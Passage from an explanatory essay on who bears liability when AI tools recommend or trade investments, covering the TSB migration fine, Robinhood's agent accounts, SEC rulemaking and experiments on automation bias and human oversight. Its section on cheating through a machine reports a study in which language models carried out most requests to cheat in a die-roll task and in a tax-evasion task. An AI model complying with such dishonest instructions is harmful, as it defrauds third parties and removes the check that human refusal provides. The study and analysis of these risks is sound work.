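According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB moved a few services early and had problems with each of them, but it did not formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no contracts with them for this work.

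On April 5, 2018, about two weeks before the main move, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident in the platform. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would raise no concerns. It also reported that three of its four most critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. SABIS had asked them only the day before. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had questioned their answers, and he did not request an updated letter once the tests were complete.

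TSB's directors did not receive the letter in their board papers. They relied on one paragraph from Abarca in a 972-page memo, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." When TSB switched systems later that month, its online, telephone and branch services all failed to some extent. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve fully.

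The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter. Parts of the letter described what SABIS expected to happen, not what it had already done. The PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", even to a company in the same group. The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly.

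The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15 percent of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30 percent because he settled early. He paid £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' income. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million, according to the PRA. The bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The case against Abarca came five years after the failure.

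The case did not involve AI, but a vendor could write a similar letter about a model. Suppose the vendor of the bond tool used by the retiree's broker-dealer writes that it is confident in the latest version and expects no surprises from the remaining tests. An executive in Abarca's position would need to ask which tests were complete, look at the results, and ask again before brokers started using the new version, none of which requires knowing how the model works internally.

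The regime could also reach managers like those at Western, whom the SEC did not sue over the L Bonds. If a UK firm gave its brokers too little time to check a tool's recommendations, regulators could investigate the senior manager responsible for that area. A more junior manager who had made the decision might fall outside these duties, but the senior manager would still have to explain allowing it.

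In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes to the regime, mainly to cut firms' compliance costs. One would require regulators' advance approval for fewer senior roles, which would not by itself weaken the duty to take reasonable steps. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, said the same year that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including this regime.

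Legal history offers some support for naming a person. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations and corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. These officeholders can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder unless the law requires one.

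### Objective standards and faults that users could not detect

Someone still has to decide how careful the broker, executive or firm should have been. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law should judge people who use AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care.

Their argument starts with laws that make liability depend on what a defendant knew or intended. An analyst who knowingly exaggerates the safety of a bond may be committing fraud. If software produces the same exaggeration and nobody at the firm knows, there may be no one with the required intent. A firm could then reduce its legal risk by replacing the analyst with software.

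Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by treating AI programs as agents of the people who use them. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ask whether the people behind it met a standard of conduct. Where a human would owe a higher duty, such as an investment adviser's fiduciary duty, a firm using software would owe it too. Laws that depend on a person's actual state of mind are often written that way to protect liberty, for example by making people less afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to software because software has no liberty to protect.

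But the people using the software have liberty, and a broker might stop using a helpful tool for fear of liability. In investment advice, removing the need to prove intent is a smaller change than it sounds, because Regulation Best Interest already applies without such proof. The argument matters more for fraud laws. Ayres and Balkin point to a 2023 Senate bill that would have removed the need to prove intent in some securities cases involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Congress did not pass it.

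*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) questions the premise that AI has no relevant intentions. It cites experiments in which autonomous agents pursued goals persistently and formed strategies, and proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional. Ayres and Balkin claimed only that programs existing in 2024 lacked such intentions. Their main conclusion does not depend on that claim, since a firm could be just as responsible for an agent with intentions as for one without.

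A harder problem is that objective standards might punish users for faults they could not have detected. A standard of reasonable care mostly avoids this, because it requires users to find only the faults that a reasonable check would reveal. Ayres and Balkin even accept that errors may one day become rare enough for users to reasonably rely on language models without checking.

The objection is stronger against the comparison with employers, who pay for an employee's negligence even if they supervised carefully. If the law treated software the same way, a firm would have to pay whenever its tool made a mistake that a careful analyst would have avoided, however well the firm had tested the tool.

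That seems defensible for firms. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and a hidden fault causes a $60,000 loss in one in every 1,000. Ten customers would lose $600,000 in total, or $60 per recommendation. The firm could insure against this, raise its prices or make the vendor share the cost. If the tool saved less than $60 per recommendation, it would do more financial harm than good, and the firm should stop using it. The retiree cannot spread a $60,000 loss across thousands of transactions.

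An individual broker doesn't either, so it would be unfair to make the broker pay for the same hidden fault. The broker should be liable only for visible problems, such as the size of the purchase.

Whether a fault can be detected also depends on who is looking. A broker who passes on 20 picks a month could not tell whether 2 percent or 10 percent of such bonds default, but a firm that combined the results from all its brokers might. Courts should ask what a reasonable firm would have tested, to avoid rewarding firms that never check. Abarca knew that some of the tests were unfinished when he received the letter, though he did not know that the new platform would fail.

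Better tools will make this harder. If a tool makes a serious mistake only once in 10,000 recommendations, a broker who trusts it is probably not careless, and a firm that tests it properly may not be either. At that rate, a million recommendations would still harm 100 customers. Article 54(1) would not guarantee them compensation if the firm had assessed suitability properly, and under AB 316 they would still need grounds for holding someone liable. Only a rule that made the firm pay without proof of fault would ensure that they recovered their losses.

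## Robinhood's AI agent accounts, where the customer gives the approval

Since May 2026, Robinhood customers have been able to let an AI agent trade for them, either by approving each trade or by allowing the agent to trade without asking. Robinhood's terms put all the risk of the software's mistakes on the customer rather than the firm, so the person who authorizes the trades also bears the loss.

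### From outside agents to agents in the app

Robinhood (2026) launched the accounts on May 27 under the name Agentic Trading. A customer opens a separate brokerage account, puts money into it, and connects an agent from another company, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The agent can trade only with the money in that account. The customer chooses the amount, and the launch announcement mentions no maximum. If the retiree put in $80,000 of their $200,000, the agent could lose all of it but could not trade with the other $120,000.

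The agent can view more of the customer's money than it can spend. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the balances, holdings and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. If the retiree kept all their savings at Robinhood, the agent could calculate that a purchase would use 40 percent of them. It would have no information about the retiree's age or upcoming medical bills unless the retiree provided it.

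Customers get a notification after every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. These features help a customer stop a bad strategy, but only after the first bad trade. Robinhood said that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without approval if the customer has told it not to ask.

At first the agents could buy only stocks. By November they could also trade options and cryptocurrency, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. About 200,000 customers had opened accounts by then, and their agents had traded more than $1.6 billion. That is about $8,000 per account, but the total includes the same money each time an agent trades with it, so it doesn't measure how much customers have at risk.

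In September, Robinhood (2026) announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside the Robinhood app. The customer names the agent, picks a model from a list and types instructions. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. The customer must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

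### What the customer agrees to

Customers who open an agent account accept that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Robinhood says that it is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions and that customers must make sure the agent is working as intended.

Most of this is a fair description of an outside agent, since the customer chose the agent and Robinhood cannot inspect a model that runs on another company's computers. The word "monitor" is more doubtful, because Robinhood also promised that its support staff could compare what a customer had asked an agent to do with what the agent did. If Robinhood can do this after a dispute, it could probably also look for warning signs earlier, such as an agent buying and selling the same stock fifty times in a day.

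Robinhood used the same wording on its web page for the in-app agents, where it fits less well because Robinhood chooses which models to offer and connects them to its trading system. In its *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the agent before its release, Robinhood calls the agent a "first-party experience" that runs on another company's model. Robinhood supplied the agent's tools, preloaded skills, and a memory that adapted its behavior to the user's holdings and earlier conversations. Yet under the same contract, Robinhood did not "author or endorse" what the agent wrote, and nothing it wrote was a recommendation. The terms for customers may differ.

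Robinhood disclaims responsibility for its own AI in terms similar to those it uses for outside agents, although it is much more closely involved with its own AI. Its Cortex Assistant is a chatbot for paying subscribers that can answer questions about investments and fill in an order. Under the February 2026 agreement for Cortex, Robinhood owns the technology, but the chatbot's answers are not recommendations and the customer must verify them. The main practical difference from an outside agent is that Cortex cannot trade until the customer presses a button to confirm the order.

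The employee contract also made users responsible for any market manipulation by their agents, even if the user had not intended it. But the contract can't change the legal definition of manipulation. US commodities law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it, as lawyers at Husch Blackwell noted on LexBlog in July 2026. If an agent develops a habit of placing and cancelling orders by itself, the required intent may be missing, which is the problem Ayres and Balkin described.

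Nor can these terms waive Regulation Best Interest or FINRA's rules where they apply. The retiree's protection therefore depends mostly on whether they do.

### Why a broker's duties may not apply

Suppose the retiree connects an outside agent, deposits $80,000 and asks it to find undervalued small companies. The agent spends all the money on one company's shares, which then fall by 75 percent. The retiree loses $60,000, as in the bond case.

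A human broker who suggested those shares would have had to understand the company and consider whether it should make up 40 percent of a 68-year-old's savings, but Robinhood only received an order. *The SEC's data analytics rule and the "Netflix problem" in securities regulation* (Tierney, 2023) explains that Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation, so it does not protect self-directed investors who receive none. Robinhood describes the agent account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". That label would not help Robinhood if it had recommended the shares, but in this example they were chosen by an agent the retiree had selected.

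The agent's developer did something closer to a human adviser's job. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains that a developer may have to register as an investment adviser if its agent gives paid advice about securities, and as a broker if its agent places trades for others.

A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could point out in its defense that most customers use the chatbot for other things, that it charges the same whether they ask about stocks or recipes, and that Robinhood carries out the trades. It could also cite a 1985 Supreme Court ruling that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register, because the advice was not personal. That ruling would be less helpful to the developer of an agent that had read the retiree's account history and then chosen shares for them.

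The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider it unsettled whether the adviser would be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the system to customers. They think the SEC may answer this through individual enforcement cases, which could take years.

Unlike the customer whose broker used a vendor's tool, the retiree is the developer's own customer and so might have a contract claim against the developer. The developer's terms would probably limit that claim, and a court might also blame the retiree for letting an agent put everything into one stock. With an in-app agent, the retiree deals with Robinhood and may have no contract with the developer.

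Some of Robinhood's duties apply to every order, whoever thought of it. It must look for the best available terms, keep records and protect customers' data. It must also vet customers before they trade options, which it failed to do properly in the case FINRA settled in 2021. Agents complicate this vetting, because a customer with ten years' experience may let an agent with no track record choose the options.

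But apart from the check on options customers, these duties are about handling orders and data properly. Robinhood could get the retiree an excellent price for shares the retiree should never have bought. On this view of the law, only the retiree had to judge whether the purchase was sensible, and the retiree had used an agent to get help with that judgment.

### When an agent's pick might count as Robinhood's recommendation

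The argument that Robinhood recommends nothing is weaker for its in-app agents. If the retiree asks an in-app agent what to do with $80,000 and it names three stocks, the answer looks much like the tailored lists of securities that FINRA's guidance generally treats as recommendations.

According to Roberts, Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and compares following one to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that the customer found elsewhere. It fits less well if Robinhood selects the agent, connects it to its trading system or charges for its answers.

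Robinhood could also argue that another company's model writes the answers. That argument would not help it much with FINRA, which treats a vendor's AI tools like a firm's own, and would not help at all for Cortex if Robinhood owns the technology, as the agreement states.

The customer's approval does not settle who is accountable either. Customers have always had to agree before a broker could act on a recommendation. The retiree agreed to buy the bond, but that did not make it the retiree's own idea.

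Who made the decision also depends on the customer's instruction. A customer who tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford stock, or to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2 percent, has made the decision. A customer who asks for a portfolio has left the choice of investments to the agent. If regulators treated that choice as Robinhood's, the arrangement would look more like a managed account than a broker's suggestion. A broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account generally has to register as an investment adviser.

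One of Robinhood's affiliates is a registered adviser that manages clients' portfolios. The retiree could give the $80,000 to that affiliate, which would owe them a fiduciary duty, or to an in-app agent, which Robinhood says is not giving advice. The retiree might not notice the difference, since both are Robinhood products.

Robinhood promotes the agents with sample instructions, which raises the separate issue of whether the samples are themselves recommendations. One asks an agent to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Robinhood says its examples are not recommendations, and this one probably isn't, because everyone sees it and it names no company. It would be more likely to count as one if the app tailored it, for example by showing it only to customers who had recently sold their other technology stocks.

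In the launch publicity, a Robinhood executive said that "you're at a disadvantage if you're not using Robinhood". The statement is unlikely to be a recommendation because it promotes a service rather than a trade, but FINRA's advertising rules still require such claims to be fair and balanced.

The customer's approval may also become a formality. In the version that employees tested, an agent could run a task every minute. The regular US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so a task that proposed a trade each time would produce 390 approval requests. Spending 30 seconds on each would take more than three hours. Most people would stop reading the requests or turn approvals off. Employees who turned them off also accepted that they might not see information that the law required Robinhood to display.

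### The letter from seven House Democrats

A few weeks before the launch, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins touched on AI agents in a speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy", but he was giving his own views, not announcing a rule.

On June 23, seven House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions about agents that trade for retail investors. The letter, from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), describes AI developers as operating largely outside securities regulation. Three of the questions are about who is accountable:

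- Question 4 asks what obligations and liability developers have when their agents trade for retail investors.
- Question 6 asks whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest.
- Question 7 asks when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or associated person.

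Existing law answers part of question 6. Using an agent does not release a broker from its duties to keep records and seek good terms for a trade. Regulation Best Interest, however, imposes no duty if the broker recommends nothing. Question 4 depends partly on question 7, since a developer that counted as an adviser would owe its users a fiduciary duty. If the developer did not count as an adviser, the retiree would have to rely mainly on contract and negligence law.

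The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, trade approvals and transaction logs. Robinhood offers versions of several of these, but a broker can remove features it adds voluntarily. FINRA has also suggested its own safeguards for agents.

The lawmakers asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on the blog elmerdata.ai, reports no public reply as of August 13. The post adds that the SEC does not have to answer, because the signers belong to the minority party and their letter is not a subpoena.

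The same post identifies the weakness in Atkins's principle. When Robinhood provides the account, another company provides the agent, and the customer connects them, it is unclear which of them "deployed" the tool. Robinhood is the natural answer for the in-app agents, which it announced three months after the letter. If the SEC applied Atkins's principle to those agents, Robinhood would have trouble relying on its disclaimers.

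### The SEC's 2023 proposal

The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to a proposal, issued in July 2023 by a vote of 3 to 2 (Powell, 2023), that would have made recommendations matter less. The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2023), covered technology that firms use to "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" how people invest. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect rather than just disclose it.

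Suppose a broker earns 50 cents whenever a customer trades, and it tests two designs for its app. Customers trade 8 times a month with the first design and 20 times with the second, but their results are no better with the second. The second design earns the broker $10 a month per customer instead of $4. Neither design recommends anything, so Regulation Best Interest would not apply. Under the proposal, the broker would probably have had to drop or change the second design.

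An in-app agent could create the same conflict. Robinhood charges no commission on stock trades, but trading firms pay it for sending them customers' orders, so it can earn more when an agent trades more often. The proposal would probably have required Robinhood to check whether its choice of models, tools and default settings encouraged more frequent trading.

Tierney, a law professor who supported the proposal, argued that it would fill a major gap because technology can influence investors without recommending anything. He also suggested that a person who passes on software's recommendations may act as a buffer by interpreting and judging them first. Investors who use the software directly have no such buffer. How much protection they lose depends on how much judgment the person would have added, and the brokers who sold L Bonds added little.

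Critics objected that the proposal departed from the usual approach of disclosing conflicts. It would also have required firms to set up extensive testing and governance, according to Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers*. On disclosure, Tierney answered that ordinary investors cannot protect themselves from conflicts inside technology they do not understand. That seems right for an AI agent, because its user could read a full description of the conflict and still not know whether it had affected a particular trade.

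The proposal's breadth is harder to defend. The SEC's description of the covered technology included lookup tables and correlation matrices, which are much simpler than AI. A retirement calculator on a broker's website forecasts investment results, so the broker might have had to test it for conflicts. Some firms would probably have removed useful features to avoid the cost. A narrower rule could have covered only software that learns from customers' behavior or trades for them.

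The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with 13 others. *SEC Withdraws Proposed Rules Affecting Investment Advisors, Funds and Broker-Dealers* (Mikkelson and Occhipinto, 2025) describes the withdrawals as part of a dramatic shift away from regulation under Atkins. The SEC would have to start the rulemaking process again to revive the idea.

Even if the SEC had adopted it, the proposal might not have covered the accounts that Robinhood launched in May 2026. It applied to technology that brokers and advisers use with investors, whereas the investor brings an outside agent to the broker. It also dealt with conflicts of interest, not mistakes. If the retiree's agent had put $80,000 into one small company because it misread the company's financial statements, and nobody had profited from the error, the proposal would not have made anyone pay for the loss.

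## Experiments on people who pass on machine advice

Tierney thought that a person who passes on software's recommendations might protect customers by judging the recommendations first. Regulation Best Interest and California's law on insurance denials similarly rest on the assumptions that the person can recognize bad advice and that a legal duty will make them look for it. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, more often with doctors than with financial advisers.

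### How often professionals accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

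The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a hospital probably would not keep a product that was wrong 30 percent of the time. Radiologists using a better product would see fewer errors, but they might also check it less.

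People resist wrong advice more easily when they can see the answer for themselves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. When the AI was wrong about an easy case, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. Similarly, a broker can spot an oversized purchase more easily than a misjudged chance of default.

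Some of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who earn more by finishing tasks quickly, and gave them tasks on subjects they knew nothing about. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing work like their own. But the mammogram experiment, which also had experts doing familiar work, found a large effect.

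Professionals can also trust a machine too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access to a large language model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it apparently ignored a lot of good advice. A rule that only encouraged brokers to overrule their tools could therefore make their recommendations worse.

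### What makes people check more carefully

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found in an experiment that medical professionals who assess tissue samples relied more on AI advice under a time limit. More experienced professionals relied on it less, which protects them from bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice.

Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as an AI's. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Accepting a decision also reportedly took less work than correcting it when Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches.

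Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong advice more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce over-reliance if checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. For example, an explanation that a bond suits the retiree because they will not need the money for ten years is useful, since the broker can ask the retiree whether that is true. But if the explanation is that the issuer's "credit profile is improving", the broker can check little without redoing the research.

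*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people over-rely on an AI less if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. For a broker, this would mean choosing a few investments for the retiree before opening the tool. It would also satisfy SEC staff, who want brokers to compare alternatives early, but it would use up much of the time the tool saves.

Warnings are easier to provide than the information and time people need to check a system's advice. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that human overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this a vague recognition of human fallibility. A doctor who is aware of the bias may still lack the patient's file, and a broker may still have no more than three minutes per customer.

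There is much less evidence on personal liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but being accountable to an experimenter is different from facing a lawsuit or losing a license. None of the experiments described here put participants at risk of either, so they cannot show whether the threat of a $12,500 penalty, like the one each Western broker paid, would have made a broker read the prospectus.

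### Bankers who revised an AI's advice

The closest experiment to the retiree's situation took place at a large German savings bank in 2021. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. The bank was considering offering these loans to customers as investments. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the model's risk ratings. They could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation.

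Seeing the model's ratings moved the bankers' recommendations closer to the model's, but their final recommendations still differed from it 30 percent of the time. Their recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The bankers must have had some sense of when to disagree with the model, but not enough to improve on it. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, overruling it at random in 30 percent of cases would cut accuracy to 58 percent. The bankers worked under good conditions, since they judged each loan before seeing the AI's rating and earned no commission. But they could not talk to the borrower or the customer, which is where a human adviser might add the most.

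In the second stage, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten loans, using money the researchers provided. Some got advice from the AI alone, while others got advice they knew came from a banker working with AI. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, customers followed it 68.3 percent of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79.2 percent when a banker was involved.

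The customers did not seem to think the banker had improved the advice. They followed it about as often when the researchers attributed it to a banker without mentioning AI, and a later online experiment suggested that emotional trust was the main reason. The effect was stronger for riskier loans. Customers earned more by following the advice, but a banker's involvement would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too. If the retiree bought the bond partly because a broker recommended it, the broker increased the risk of harm even if they added nothing to the analysis.

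A chatbot can be more persuasive than a person. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. The study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. The effect was just as large when participants learned that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in the sale. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

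The two studies measured different things. The German customers received a fixed recommendation and a risk rating, while the chatbot could argue for its fund. A broker who repeats a chatbot's arguments might combine both advantages, but neither experiment tested this.

### Whom observers blame

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, was in charge, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake.

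When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies. In the first study, participants gave a machine in charge of the car an average of 68 points of blame if its backup was also a machine, but 57 if its backup was a human.

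These experiments give some support to Elish's moral crumple zone, but the effect may be small. In the last of the five studies, a representative US sample of 2,000 people read realistic newspaper articles about the crashes, and the gap was 2.6 points. An earlier group of 375 read the same kind of article and showed a gap of nearly 11 points, so the realistic format does not explain the whole drop.

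A broker who misses a tool's bad pick is like the backup driver who fails to step in, though the comparison is loose because a broker has more time and earns a commission. Participants also judged the cars before most people had used a chatbot, and their views may have changed since.

Newer experiments have examined what happens when a professional disagrees with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study, published in NEJM AI in 2025, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, where the radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed, a little over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

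Holding the radiologist more responsible in that situation is partly reasonable, because the radiologist had a warning and dismissed it. A broker who sold the bond after a tool flagged it as too risky would deserve less sympathy than one who had no warning. But jurors hear only about the disagreements that ended badly. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and five of the patients have a bleed. A radiologist who rightly dismisses the 95 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real bleed will be in court over the missed bleed. Information about error rates can help jurors see this. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

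Whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result also affected the verdict. In a follow-up with 282 participants, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53 percent for one who read it both before and after seeing the result. Deciding first may therefore protect the professional as well as the patient. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem.

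In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked whether experts and ordinary people judge such cases differently. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors might have made the same decision.

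When the AI had recommended the standard dose, 1,202 American adults gave doctors who accepted the advice an average rating of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. Among 248 German physicians, the averages were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it. The American results matched those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had put the same case to 2,000 adults.

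If arbitrators think the same way, a broker worried about liability has a good reason to agree with the tool whenever its pick looks conventional. Liability would then encourage the rubber-stamping it is supposed to prevent. Records showing that the broker had assessed the customer independently could counter this, as the second reading did for the radiologist. Still, these experiments used short written cases, without lawyers, witnesses or deliberation. Participants also judged only the doctor, so the results do not show how they would have divided damages among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

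### Cheating through a machine

The person who passes on a machine's advice may also give the machine its instructions, as may a firm's managers. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

In the first experiment, 597 people took part in a task with ten die rolls. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. The rest of the participants had a machine report for them, and the way they instructed it made a large difference:

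| How the person instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule for each number rolled | About 75 percent |
| Choosing example data for it to learn from | About 50 percent |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15 percent |

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The dial let people get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for one. A manager who would never write "recommend the bond with the highest commission" might still set a tool to maximize revenue and let it find that bond.

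When people gave written instructions in the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they made these requests of humans about as often as of machines. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die-roll task and 60 percent in a task about evading tax.

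This is the best evidence here for keeping a person between a firm and its customers, because people sometimes refuse dishonest instructions. But the human agents could read the instruction. A broker who receives a biased pick sees only the pick, and won't know there is a reason to refuse it unless someone reveals how the firm set up the tool.

The stakes were also tiny: reporting a 6 every time earned 60 cents, compared with about 35 cents for an honest person. People might cheat less if they could lose their jobs, or more if they stood to gain a $2,400 commission. The four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from 2023 or 2024, so their rates of obedience are weak evidence about the models firms use now. The finding about people and their instructions depends less on the model, because participants in the first two experiments did not use language models.

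### Whether to require human oversight

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies. Drawing on earlier research of this kind, he argued that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart.

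Green argues that such policies can be worse than useless. An agency that would struggle to defend using a flawed algorithm on its own can point to the official who has the final say. The official's presence makes the algorithm seem safe without fixing it, and gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame. Green was writing about government, but Cigna has used its doctors' signatures in much the same way. The experiment at the German bank shows how a person can increase trust in advice without making it more accurate.

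The main reply is that most oversight fails because it is poorly designed, and that an institution can test whether its own version works. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan evaluators reviewed an algorithm's recommendations. Some could see the main factors behind each recommendation. They chose better cases to overrule, typically those in which the factors did not fit the recommendation, though they did not overrule the algorithm much more often than the others. Evaluators working with the algorithm rejected fewer qualified borrowers without a significant increase in risky approvals, but disagreeing with it too often made their decisions worse.

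Green could accept most of this. The article proposes that agencies be required to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Without that evidence, Green would not let the agency go ahead, whereas an agency that trusts its officials would use the algorithm and fix problems as they appear. The investment rules mostly take the second approach. FINRA suggests that firms test their tools, but neither Rule 2111 nor Regulation Best Interest requires a firm to prove that its brokers can catch a tool's mistakes.

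Such a test would have to count two kinds of error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 10 are wrong. A broker who accepts them all makes 90 good decisions. So does a broker who rejects five of the bad recommendations and five of the good ones. The second broker may have protected five customers from serious losses while sending five others to a slightly worse investment, but both brokers would get the same score on a simple measure of accuracy.

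The test would also have to be large. If a firm planted 20 bad recommendations in one broker's queue and the broker stopped 16, the broker's true success rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. A firm with 50 brokers could plant 1,000 across their queues and get a much better estimate of whether its oversight works, though it still could not say much about any one broker.
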